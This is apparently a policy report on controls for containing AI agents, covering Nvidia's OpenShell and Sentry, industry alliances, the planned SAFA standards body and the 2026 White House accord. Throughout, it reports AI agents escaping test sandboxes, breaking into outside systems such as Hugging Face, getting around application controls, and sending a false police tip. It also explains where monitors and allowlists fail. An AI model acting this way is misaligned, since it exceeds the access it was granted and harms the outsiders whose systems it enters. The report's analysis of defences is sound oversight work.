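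The policy can be more specific than an allowlist of addresses. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read from a service but not write to it. If the agent tries to change a file there, the supervisor compares the request with the policy and refuses. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had run under such a rule, it might have been able to read the Philadelphia police website but not submit a tip through it, whereas an allowlist that permitted the whole site would have allowed both.

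Like Cloudflare's product, OpenShell can also let the agent use a service without showing it the password. If the agent needs something that its policy forbids, it can ask for more access. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that the supervisor can check a policy's permissions with a prover, a program that uses formal logic to establish what a set of rules allows. This is stronger than testing a few sample requests because it can cover every request the rules describe, but it cannot establish that the operator wanted those rules.

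Nvidia tested the system for requesting access by telling agents to get write permission for a protected code repository, in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. According to Biometric Update, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. The error is a good reason to put a fixed check behind any model that answers approval requests, including the second agent that can do so in Codex.

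The test is weak evidence that OpenShell can contain a determined agent. Nvidia tested its own product against one target for nine hours in total, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had several days. The proposal that the reviewer mistakenly approved was malformed, which may have made it easier to catch than a well-formed one containing the same permission.

OpenShell would have helped more with Anthropic's failures that summer than with OpenAI's. Anthropic's three break-ins began with a connection that a configuration error had left open. In a system that blocks access by default, a forgotten rule leaves the agent without access, so such mistakes are less dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared internal service that they were allowed to use. An OpenShell policy that permitted the same service would have left the same escape route open, unless it also limited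 what the agents could ask the service to do.

According to the launch text that Gibson reproduces, agents in all the incidents circumvented controls in the application to complete their tasks. This description suits Nvidia's product but matches the record less well, because in Anthropic's cases the models used a connection that nobody had closed.

### Sentry and the claim of milliseconds

A sandbox offers little protection once an agent takes over the computer that runs it, because the agent can then usually switch off other software on the same machine. Sentry moves part of the monitoring to a separate processor, Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic. An agent that controls the main processor doesn't automatically control this one.

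Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in one of Nvidia's server designs, the BlueField-4 sits on the path between the agent and its model. This position lets a monitor inspect each exchange and end the agent's loop by cutting the link. Sentry can also verify an agent's identity, record its activity and apply rules on which data and services it may reach.

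Nvidia claims that if an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry will quarantine and stop it within milliseconds. HotHardware notes that there are few details about what this means, and the launch coverage cites no independent test. The figure may well be accurate for the final step, since a network processor can block a connection very quickly, but it matters whether the figure also includes the time needed to detect the problem. A breach of a fixed rule, such as a connection to a forbidden address, is easy to recognise quickly. Inspecting an agent's requests and reasoning, as Sentry also does, is harder. Sentry can interrupt legitimate work or mistake an attack for normal activity, in which case a fast cutoff would not help.

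Before the July breach, OpenAI lost far more time to missing monitoring and a decision to continue after an alert than faster hardware could have saved. A Sentry device that stopped the agents automatically might have prevented the breach. But an operator could instead have set it to alert a person and wait, which is tempting when stopping for a false alarm would end days of costly work.

### Who is using Nvidia's platform?

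Nvidia counts more than 100 organisations working with the platform's technologies, but their levels of commitment vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes several arrangements. SpaceXAI uses the platform with its Grok models and with coding agents from Cursor. Salesforce and Nvidia have connected OpenShell to Slack so that staff can see what an agent has done and approve or reject its requests for more access. SAP contributes engineering work to OpenShell and is building it into the software that runs its customers' agents. The robotics companies Figure, Gecko Robotics and Skild AI are also building with it.

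Anthropic is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with Claude Managed Agents, a service for customers' agents. Among frontier developers, its involvement matters most here because it had to explain three break-ins. But the incidents arose mainly in its internal work and its partners' tests, which this integration does not cover.

Other partners supply features that OpenShell lacks. IBM's identity software distinguishes an agent from the person it represents and can record both when the agent acts. A second IBM product issues short-lived credentials. Microsoft, Canonical and Red Hat were working with OpenShell by June, when Nvidia (2026) announced plans to support it on Windows and versions of Linux.

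Accounts of Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers, show how loosely people can use the word "partner". Help Net Security quotes its chief executive as saying that the company is using the reference design, while Biometric Update describes it as working towards an integration. Both may be true of different parts, but the partner list does not show which parts were running.

Google, OpenAI, Meta, AMD and Intel were not on the list at launch. HotHardware says this is because they all compete with Nvidia in AI chips. That probably explains AMD's absence, but it fits Intel less well, because Intel joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. Two of the three companies planning the new standards body had therefore not adopted the most detailed shared system for confining agents.

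### Safety engineering from a chip seller

Nvidia earns more when companies run more AI. Tom's Hardware points out that broad restrictions or a halt in development would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, and that the platform presents the company's own products as the answer. Campus Technology's *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (2026) interprets the March release of OpenShell as part of Nvidia's broader move from selling chips and servers towards supplying more of the software that runs on them.

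This objection applies more to Sentry than to OpenShell. OpenShell's licence lets anyone use, copy and change it, and it runs on ordinary processors from several makers, so a company can adopt it without buying anything from Nvidia. Nvidia advertises that OpenShell causes little delay on its Vera processors, and it gains if users later choose them. Sentry is available only on Nvidia's own servers, so a customer who wants a monitor on separate hardware has to buy that hardware from the company recommending it.

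A monitor should run on separate hardware so that it survives the loss of the machine it monitors, but that hardware need not be Nvidia's. A common standard could specify what the monitor must detect, record and stop, and AMD, Intel or any other company could then build one. Nvidia has published a reference design that others can study, but so far it depends on Nvidia's chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defends the platform by arguing that AI safety is an infrastructure problem with concrete physical limits and that better engineering is the solution, according to Tom's Hardware. He argues that nobody can rely on a model to regulate itself, because an agent that meets a bug will look for a way around it. The 2026 incidents support him on this point, since only one of the three models in Anthropic's break-ins stopped on its own.

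Huang goes further and calls the recent demands for regulation a "distraction", although Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord the day after the launch. His argument doesn't support that claim, because engineering a good sandbox doesn't determine who has to use it. A careless operator can leave OpenShell uninstalled. Someone who wants an agent to attack a website is even less likely to install it, and if they did, they would write the policy themselves. Tom's Hardware makes the related criticism that neither the platform nor much of the public debate deals with people who deliberately misuse AI.

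### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance after the Hugging Face breach to develop open security tools and models, which users can inspect, change and run themselves. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the breach as its main example. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed AI services, but they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and refused the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

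The example is a good reason to give security teams a model they control, but it has less to do with limiting agents in the first place. The alliance admits that an open model can help attackers as well as defenders. In its founding statement, it also asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. The alliance is partly a campaign for open models, which suits Nvidia because organisations that run their own models need hardware.

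The alliance started with more than 35 partners, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, and had more than 120 when the Black Hat security conference opened in Las Vegas. Its partners include Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Intel, Cisco, Hugging Face and SpaceXAI. TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not founding members.

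Much of the output the alliance lists is its members' own work. Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to a system that lets agents and services prove their identity to each other, Microsoft has a tool in which several agents search for software flaws, and Nvidia has published research software that makes an agent's behaviour easier to trace. Members can use any of these or none. The founding statement sets out no board, voting procedure or fee, and does not commit members to a minimum set of controls.

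The main joint product is a draft of guidelines for sharing what companies learn from incidents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* introduces the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which a working group of alliance members was writing. The Linux Foundation published the draft for public comment on the day Black Hat opened. SAFE is closer to a common procedure than a collection of tools is, but guidelines of this kind depend on companies choosing to report their own failures.

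### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google announced in July 2024, is older than the alliance and includes the developers that the alliance lacks. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other founders. The coalition operates under OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium that hosts international standards and open-source projects.

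The coalition mainly writes guidance. Its first areas of work included preparing security teams for AI and developing best practices and methods of assessing risk. Anyone may contribute to the technical work, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS*, and OASIS welcomes sponsorship from companies. Guidance from its members can influence how engineers design controls, but it doesn't block an agent's connection or check its token.

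Companies also face a great deal of competing guidance. The coalition is a founding participant in MOSAIC, a 2026 effort to align AI security frameworks. Other participants include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Lee, the SANS Institute's chief AI officer, said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. Two companies that both follow reputable advice on limiting their agents can therefore end up with different controls.

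### Which controls do the efforts cover, and who has to use them?

| Effort | Kinds of control | Take-up | Is use optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation | Permissions and credentials for outside services | MCP is in very wide use; its downloads do not show how many servers apply the access rules | Yes, even within MCP |
| OpenShell | Isolation, network limits, permissions, credentials, approval, logging | In use or under integration at companies including SpaceXAI, SAP and Anthropic | Yes; free to use and change |
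| Sentry | Monitoring, permissions, stopping an agent | A reference design; Anthropic is integrating its BlueField hardware | Yes; requires Nvidia hardware |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Members' separate tools and draft guidelines on sharing incident findings | More than 120 organisations | Yes |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Guidance on security and risk | Founders include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | Yes |

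MCP is far ahead in use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads in July of the software kits for building MCP connections. @IT's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026) reports that the figure was close to 500 million by September, and that ChatGPT users called MCP tools 98 times as often in August as in January. Automated systems download the kits repeatedly, so the download counts greatly exceed the number of people or companies involved. The figures also include use with connections that have weak access rules or none.

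MCP probably spread because it makes agents more useful. Its access rules came with a feature companies already wanted, so even rivals had a reason to adopt them. OpenShell covers more kinds of control than MCP, but companies have no comparable commercial incentive to adopt it. It gives operators more safety but somewhat less convenience, and much of the benefit goes to people the agents might otherwise harm. That may change if large customers begin to demand OpenShell, or if running agents without constant supervision becomes valuable enough that companies want the sandbox for their own benefit.

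The identity tools in these projects could eventually help an outsider trace an agent, but only if the agent identifies itself. IBM's software and the system that Hewlett Packard Enterprise supports let a company verify agents that present an identity, but an agent that breaks in with a stolen password presents someone else's. SAFE might help after such an attack, because a developer could recognise its own agent in the findings a victim shares. That would require the developers of the most capable agents to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-documented break-ins of 2026, were not among the founders of the alliance drafting SAFE.

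## What would the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that would write common safety requirements for the most capable AI models. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies had not announced its launch by 4 December 2026, and most public information about its design comes from one article, based on unnamed sources, in the technology news site The Information.

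### The Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The forum's *Membership* shows that Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2025. xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit business association that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. Representatives of the member companies sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping others share information. The forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports, and divides its work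 into biological, cyber and nuclear risks, AI security, and companies' safety frameworks. It has no separate programme for agents, although advice on sandboxes or credentials could fit under security.

The forum's three tasks don't include inspecting members, fining them or ordering them to hold back a model. Companies must meet certain criteria to join. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, a third-party site, these include having a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, but each company runs that review itself. A member that ignored the forum's advice on containing agents would presumably risk losing its membership at most, and the board consists of its fellow members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the developers that press reports connect with the incidents of 2026, all belonged to the forum. Membership therefore did not guarantee working controls, though this is little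 evidence about the quality of the forum's advice.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His proposal came two days before the Hugging Face breach became public, so it was not a response to the breach.

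In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described a body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not tune a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

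Hassabis suggested testing agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around guardrails. He also wanted models to produce reasoning that people can read. These are model-level safeguards because they concern how the model behaves. His recommended practices include strong internal cybersecurity, which is closer to an infrastructure control, but developers would only be "encouraged" to follow them.

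The review's timing is a bigger weakness for agent containment. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened during tests, and some of the models involved were unreleased. A review that begins at most 30 days before release may come months after a model could first do this kind of damage.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for independent audits and a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from the first day to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

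### How the plan lost its government regulator

The White House was soon considering a similar body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would oversee the new organisation.

That version stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be true, since officials who disliked the order could cite the two executives' opposition. The White House then told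 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing the body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

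Hassabis proposed voluntary tests that would later become a legal requirement for selling a model in the United States. An industry body like SAFA could run the voluntary tests, but it could not bar a model that fails from the US market. It would therefore lack the obvious way to pressure Chinese developers to take part. TechCentral had already pointed out that Hassabis's proposal did not explain how a US body would compel them to do so.

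### What FINRA can do that SAFA could not

Hassabis and the three companies modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA also licenses people who work in the securities business, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees pay for this work, an arrangement much like the Frontier Model Forum's.

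SAFA differs from FINRA in its legal position. FINRA works under the SEC, and Kahn notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it. US law also generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a brokerage can't escape an unwelcome ruling by resigning. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion can end a firm's business. Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Unless its founders sign binding contracts, a company that SAFA criticised for an insecure sandbox could leave and keep selling its models.

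Customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. The business adviser who argued in Observer for common contract terms notes that insurers required extra login checks for cyber insurance, and that companies adopted them to stay insured. Insurers are now writing policies based on AIUC-1, an independently audited standard for AI agents. A SAFA certificate could become valuable in the same way. That would give companies a reason to secure the agents they sell, but less reason to secure internal training and testing, which customers don't buy.

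FINRA's record also suggests that legal powers are not enough. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes and so has some interest in finding fault. SLCG thought at least 13 firms qualified as high-risk in the first year that FINRA could publicly label them that way, but FINRA labelled none.

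Like FINRA, SAFA would depend on the companies it is meant to judge. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. Hassabis wanted an independent majority too, but the reports on SAFA do not say whether it would have one.

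Nguyen and his co-authors would go further and divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The plan names no willing outside funder, which makes this its least practical part. Their demand for access is easier to meet. Companies now decide release by release whether to let evaluators in, and Nguyen and his co-authors want multiyear agreements that include internal models. Such agreements would let outsiders see the systems involved in the worst incidents of 2026.

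### Which of its functions would reach agent controls?

According to The Information's sources, as reported by 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. None of these functions is specifically about agents.

SAFA could address infrastructure controls most directly by making the companies' earlier promises concrete. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes this work as setting practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. A common benchmark could replace OpenAI's limit on live internet access in training and Anthropic's limit in evaluations with one rule for both activities. The rule could list the services that may stay connected,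 require companies to check the isolation before each run, and state what a company must prove before it restores access. But no published account says that SAFA intends to write such a rule, and a vaguer benchmark might only restate what each company already does.

Rules on incidents could require a company to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage, and to explain which control failed. Other developers could then check for the same weakness. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, they could have looked for internal services that gave their own sandboxes a route to the internet. Banks have similarly shared anonymised records of fraud, system failures and other losses since 2002 through ORX, an association they own. Its banking database holds more than a million events, according to the Observer piece. This shows that competitors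 can share embarrassing information, though banks also have regulators who can punish them for hiding it.

Like a duty to notify victims, reporting rules help only after a company notices the problem, so they would also need to require monitoring. The alliance that Nvidia helped form has draft guidelines on sharing incident findings, called SAFE, and SAFA would have to decide how its own rules fit with them.

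Testing before release would cover infrastructure controls only if testers examined the model together with its harness and sandbox. Testing the model alone can show whether it is good at finding security flaws or inclined to ignore instructions, but not whether a customer's network limits will hold. Even a test of the whole system covers only one setup on one day. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, because AI systems change between tests. Configuration errors allowed Anthropic's break-ins and OpenAI's escape in September. A rule to check the connection before every run might have prevented these incidents, whereas a certificate from the month before would not have.

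Accreditation would affect agents indirectly, since SAFA would decide who is qualified to audit and the auditors would examine the controls. A demanding scheme could require auditors to know how to test whether a sandbox is really cut off from the internet. But the companies will probably choose their first auditors without it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies in the September White House accord, including all three of SAFA's planners, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. As of 4 December, SAFA had accredited nobody.

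### Who would run it, and which companies would it cover?

The working group has discussed several candidates for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

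Two possible scientific advisers have more direct experience of testing AI. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano advises the government's testing centre. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His expertise would be useful, but SAFA would have to explain how he could help judge OpenAI while holding that position.

Membership is undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, although a more capable model could bring them in later. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. If Meta stayed out, SAFA would not cover a company whose models also hacked real systems in 2026. Developers of open models worry that SAFA will hold them to standards they had no part in writing,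 and the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reports.

SAFA's definition of a frontier model determines who has to be evaluated. Hassabis would use capability benchmarks and exempt everything below the threshold. That makes sense for dangers that only the strongest models pose, such as expert help with biological weapons, but it is less suitable for agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and would probably fall below a frontier threshold. It could do harm because it could submit a form on a live website. A rule covering every agent that a member runs with internet access would have applied to it.

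SAFA's planners also have to divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that already tests frontier models. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want to supplement them. The group has not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests or only support other testers. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

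A good reason to keep a government centre involved, even if SAFA has more money, is that tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks can produce findings that are sensitive for national security. Nguyen and colleagues say FINRA has never faced this problem. They want a small group with security clearance to pass on intelligence about threats, and rules agreed in advance on which findings stay secret. A private body without formal government ties would find both harder to arrange.

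### Had it launched by December?

SAFA was still a plan on 4 December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but neither the three companies nor a major news outlet had confirmed it. The companies' reported target was the end of 2026 or early 2027, and Hassabis had hoped, more ambitiously, to have a body at work before the end of 2026. Neither deadline had passed, but the plan no longer included the federal oversight Hassabis wanted.

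李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern. Most of the same companies already pay for a forum that writes best practices, so SAFA will add little unless it can also examine what its members do and act on what it finds.

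### The scientists' call for containment standards

The roughly 400 signatories of the open letter of 13 October, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, focus on the environment around the model. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to track failures. They also say that organisations developing, deploying or testing such systems "should immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems", as quoted in Observer. In engineering, "high-assurance" usually means backed by strong evidence that a system will work as intended, even under attack.

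This recommendation is more relevant to the failures of 2026 than SAFA's reported functions are. Containment applies during training and internal tests, long before a release review. The recommendation also covers contractors such as Irregular, government testers and businesses that run agents, none of which would need to join an association of frontier developers. An international body could, in principle, also cover Chinese companies.

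An international body would also be much harder to create. The three companies can found SAFA once they agree among themselves, but an international body with any authority needs governments to fund it and enforce its standards. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but US policymakers had not managed to agree on even a domestic body. The adviser in Observer supports international coordination but doubts that it will produce substantive, widely accepted rules soon.

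The two plans could be combined. SAFA could adopt a containment standard for its members' training, testing and products while governments negotiate, and an international body could later take over the standard and apply it more widely. The three companies would have to add containment to SAFA's functions, because the reported list does not include it.

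## What have the companies jointly promised governments?

One of SAFA's reported functions is to specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. In late 2026, the main promises it might cover were in the White House accord of 29 September, the Paris call of 9 November and the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December. Developers had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but the 2026 promises came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Only the White House accord includes a direct promise about such break-ins.

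### One accord with two names

President Trump signed the accord with six executives. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He had just ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

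Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is the same agreement that Trump posted under the grander name; Yeni Şafak gives its title as "Joint Commitment". Some later reports attach the December deadlines to the accord and others to the Joint Commitment, so readers can easily mistake it for two agreements.

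The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the main clauses. The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg, who rejects industry-wide coordination, could accept that, and he called the accord "a significant positive step". Each company made promises about its own models, and none agreed to inspect a rival or to act against one that breaks its promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' main shared duty is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Business Standard points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

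The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". But the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

### The four layers

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls, under which each company must monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The clause doesn't specify how, so a company could rely on infrastructure controls, model-level safeguards or both. The choice matters to outsiders because a model's own restraint proved unreliable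 in Anthropic's break-ins.

The accord's phrase "training and deployment" omits evaluations, during which the worst break-ins of 2026 happened. A company could claim that a test before release is neither training nor deployment. But the promise about hacking covers "its models" without naming a stage, so the better reading includes tests, even those that a contractor such as Irregular runs, though the accord does not say so explicitly.

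In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems. Such a team could have helped OpenAI in June, when on-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue, but only if the team had the authority to stop a run that others wanted to finish. The accord requires companies to "empower" the team but doesn't specify its powers.

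The third layer is an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." Because this standard depends on what the company intended, an auditor applying it is more likely to catch broken controls than missing ones. Anthropic intended its tests to have no internet access, so an auditor who found the open connection would have had a clear fault to report. An auditor who checked only whether existing controls worked could have missed OpenAI's failure to monitor the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach, because there was no monitor to test.

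The fourth layer is an independent committee of each company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them. Directors can insist on a delay or a larger security budget when engineers can't. However, none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government, so an outsider whose systems an agent might reach would have no way to know whether the auditor had found the controls weak.

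### The dates set on 3 December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House statement, which CNA quotes, lists SpaceX in place of xAI. It gives the first dates:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls.
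- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

All of these were pending on 4 December.

In September the companies promised to implement robust controls, but the first milestone, three months later, only requires them to announce a process for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tightened their controls by then, so the milestone may lag behind what some signatories were doing. The statement calls the January standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, the accord won't produce the common minimum that gave rivals a reason to act together.

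An auditor that starts work on 31 December may have no minimum standards to audit against for another month. The company could use that month to get the auditor's advice on the standards, but the auditor would then be judging controls it had helped to design.

It also isn't clear who counts as an external auditor. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", and LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the December duty as establishing third-party evaluation partnerships. OpenAI could argue that it met this deadline through its November agreement with four outside evaluators. But an evaluator can measure what a model is able to do without examining its sandbox, so a company could satisfy the looser description without any outsider testing its infrastructure controls.

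LaCasse, citing a Semafor report, calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, would follow from missing them. "Binding" is too strong a word for a voluntary accord, particularly for a committee meeting that the companies only aim to hold. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents, but the December milestones contain none.

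### What could an auditor test in the promise about access?

In September the companies promised to prevent models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways. The December statement uses "unexpected" instead. The White House may have paraphrased, and the signed wording hasn't changed, but the two words mean different things. An action is unintended if the company didn't want it, even if it knew the action might happen, but unexpected only if the company failed to predict it. After the summer of 2026, every developer has reason to expect that a capable model will try to leave a test environment. On a literal reading of the December wording, a company that predicted a break-in and failed to prevent it would not have broken its promise.

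Neither word refers to the owner of the system that the model enters, as "unauthorised" would have. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, internet access was intended and expected, and the fault lay in what the model did with it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is even harder to classify, because anyone may fill in the form that Claude Haiku 4.5 used. Lawyers could argue about whether that was access in an unintended way, though few people would say that Anthropic wanted the tip sent.

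An auditor could make the promise testable by asking the company to list which systems each kind of agent may reach and what it may do there. Anything outside the list would count as unexpected, so the auditor could check whether the list included the police form. The accord doesn't require companies to keep such a list, so a sensible auditor would require one before starting work.

The next check is to run an ordinary program in the sandbox and have it try to connect to outside addresses. This needs no AI model, and it would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests within minutes. OpenAI's failure in July would have been harder to find, because an auditor would have had to attack the shared internal service as the agents did. That requires skilled people, a lot of time and permission to break into a production system.

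Monitoring needs a separate test. The auditor could stage harmless escape attempts on unannounced days, then record how many the monitors catch and how long staff take to stop the run. At OpenAI, the auditor could compare that time with the company's 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. The auditor could also check a random sample of past transcripts for outside connections that nobody investigated. The auditor has to choose the sample because a company would tend to pick incidents it already knows about.

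None of this can establish that a company "ensures" its models do not hack, because tests can reveal one way out without proving that no others exist. An auditor can reasonably confirm that the company checks its isolation before every run, that its monitors catch most staged attempts, and that someone has the power to stop a run and uses it. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, an auditor cannot confirm even this, because the developer no longer controls the computers the model runs on.

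### Testing, warning and shutdown in the Paris call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some in person and others by video. The Élysée calls the resulting declaration the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while Government.nl calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

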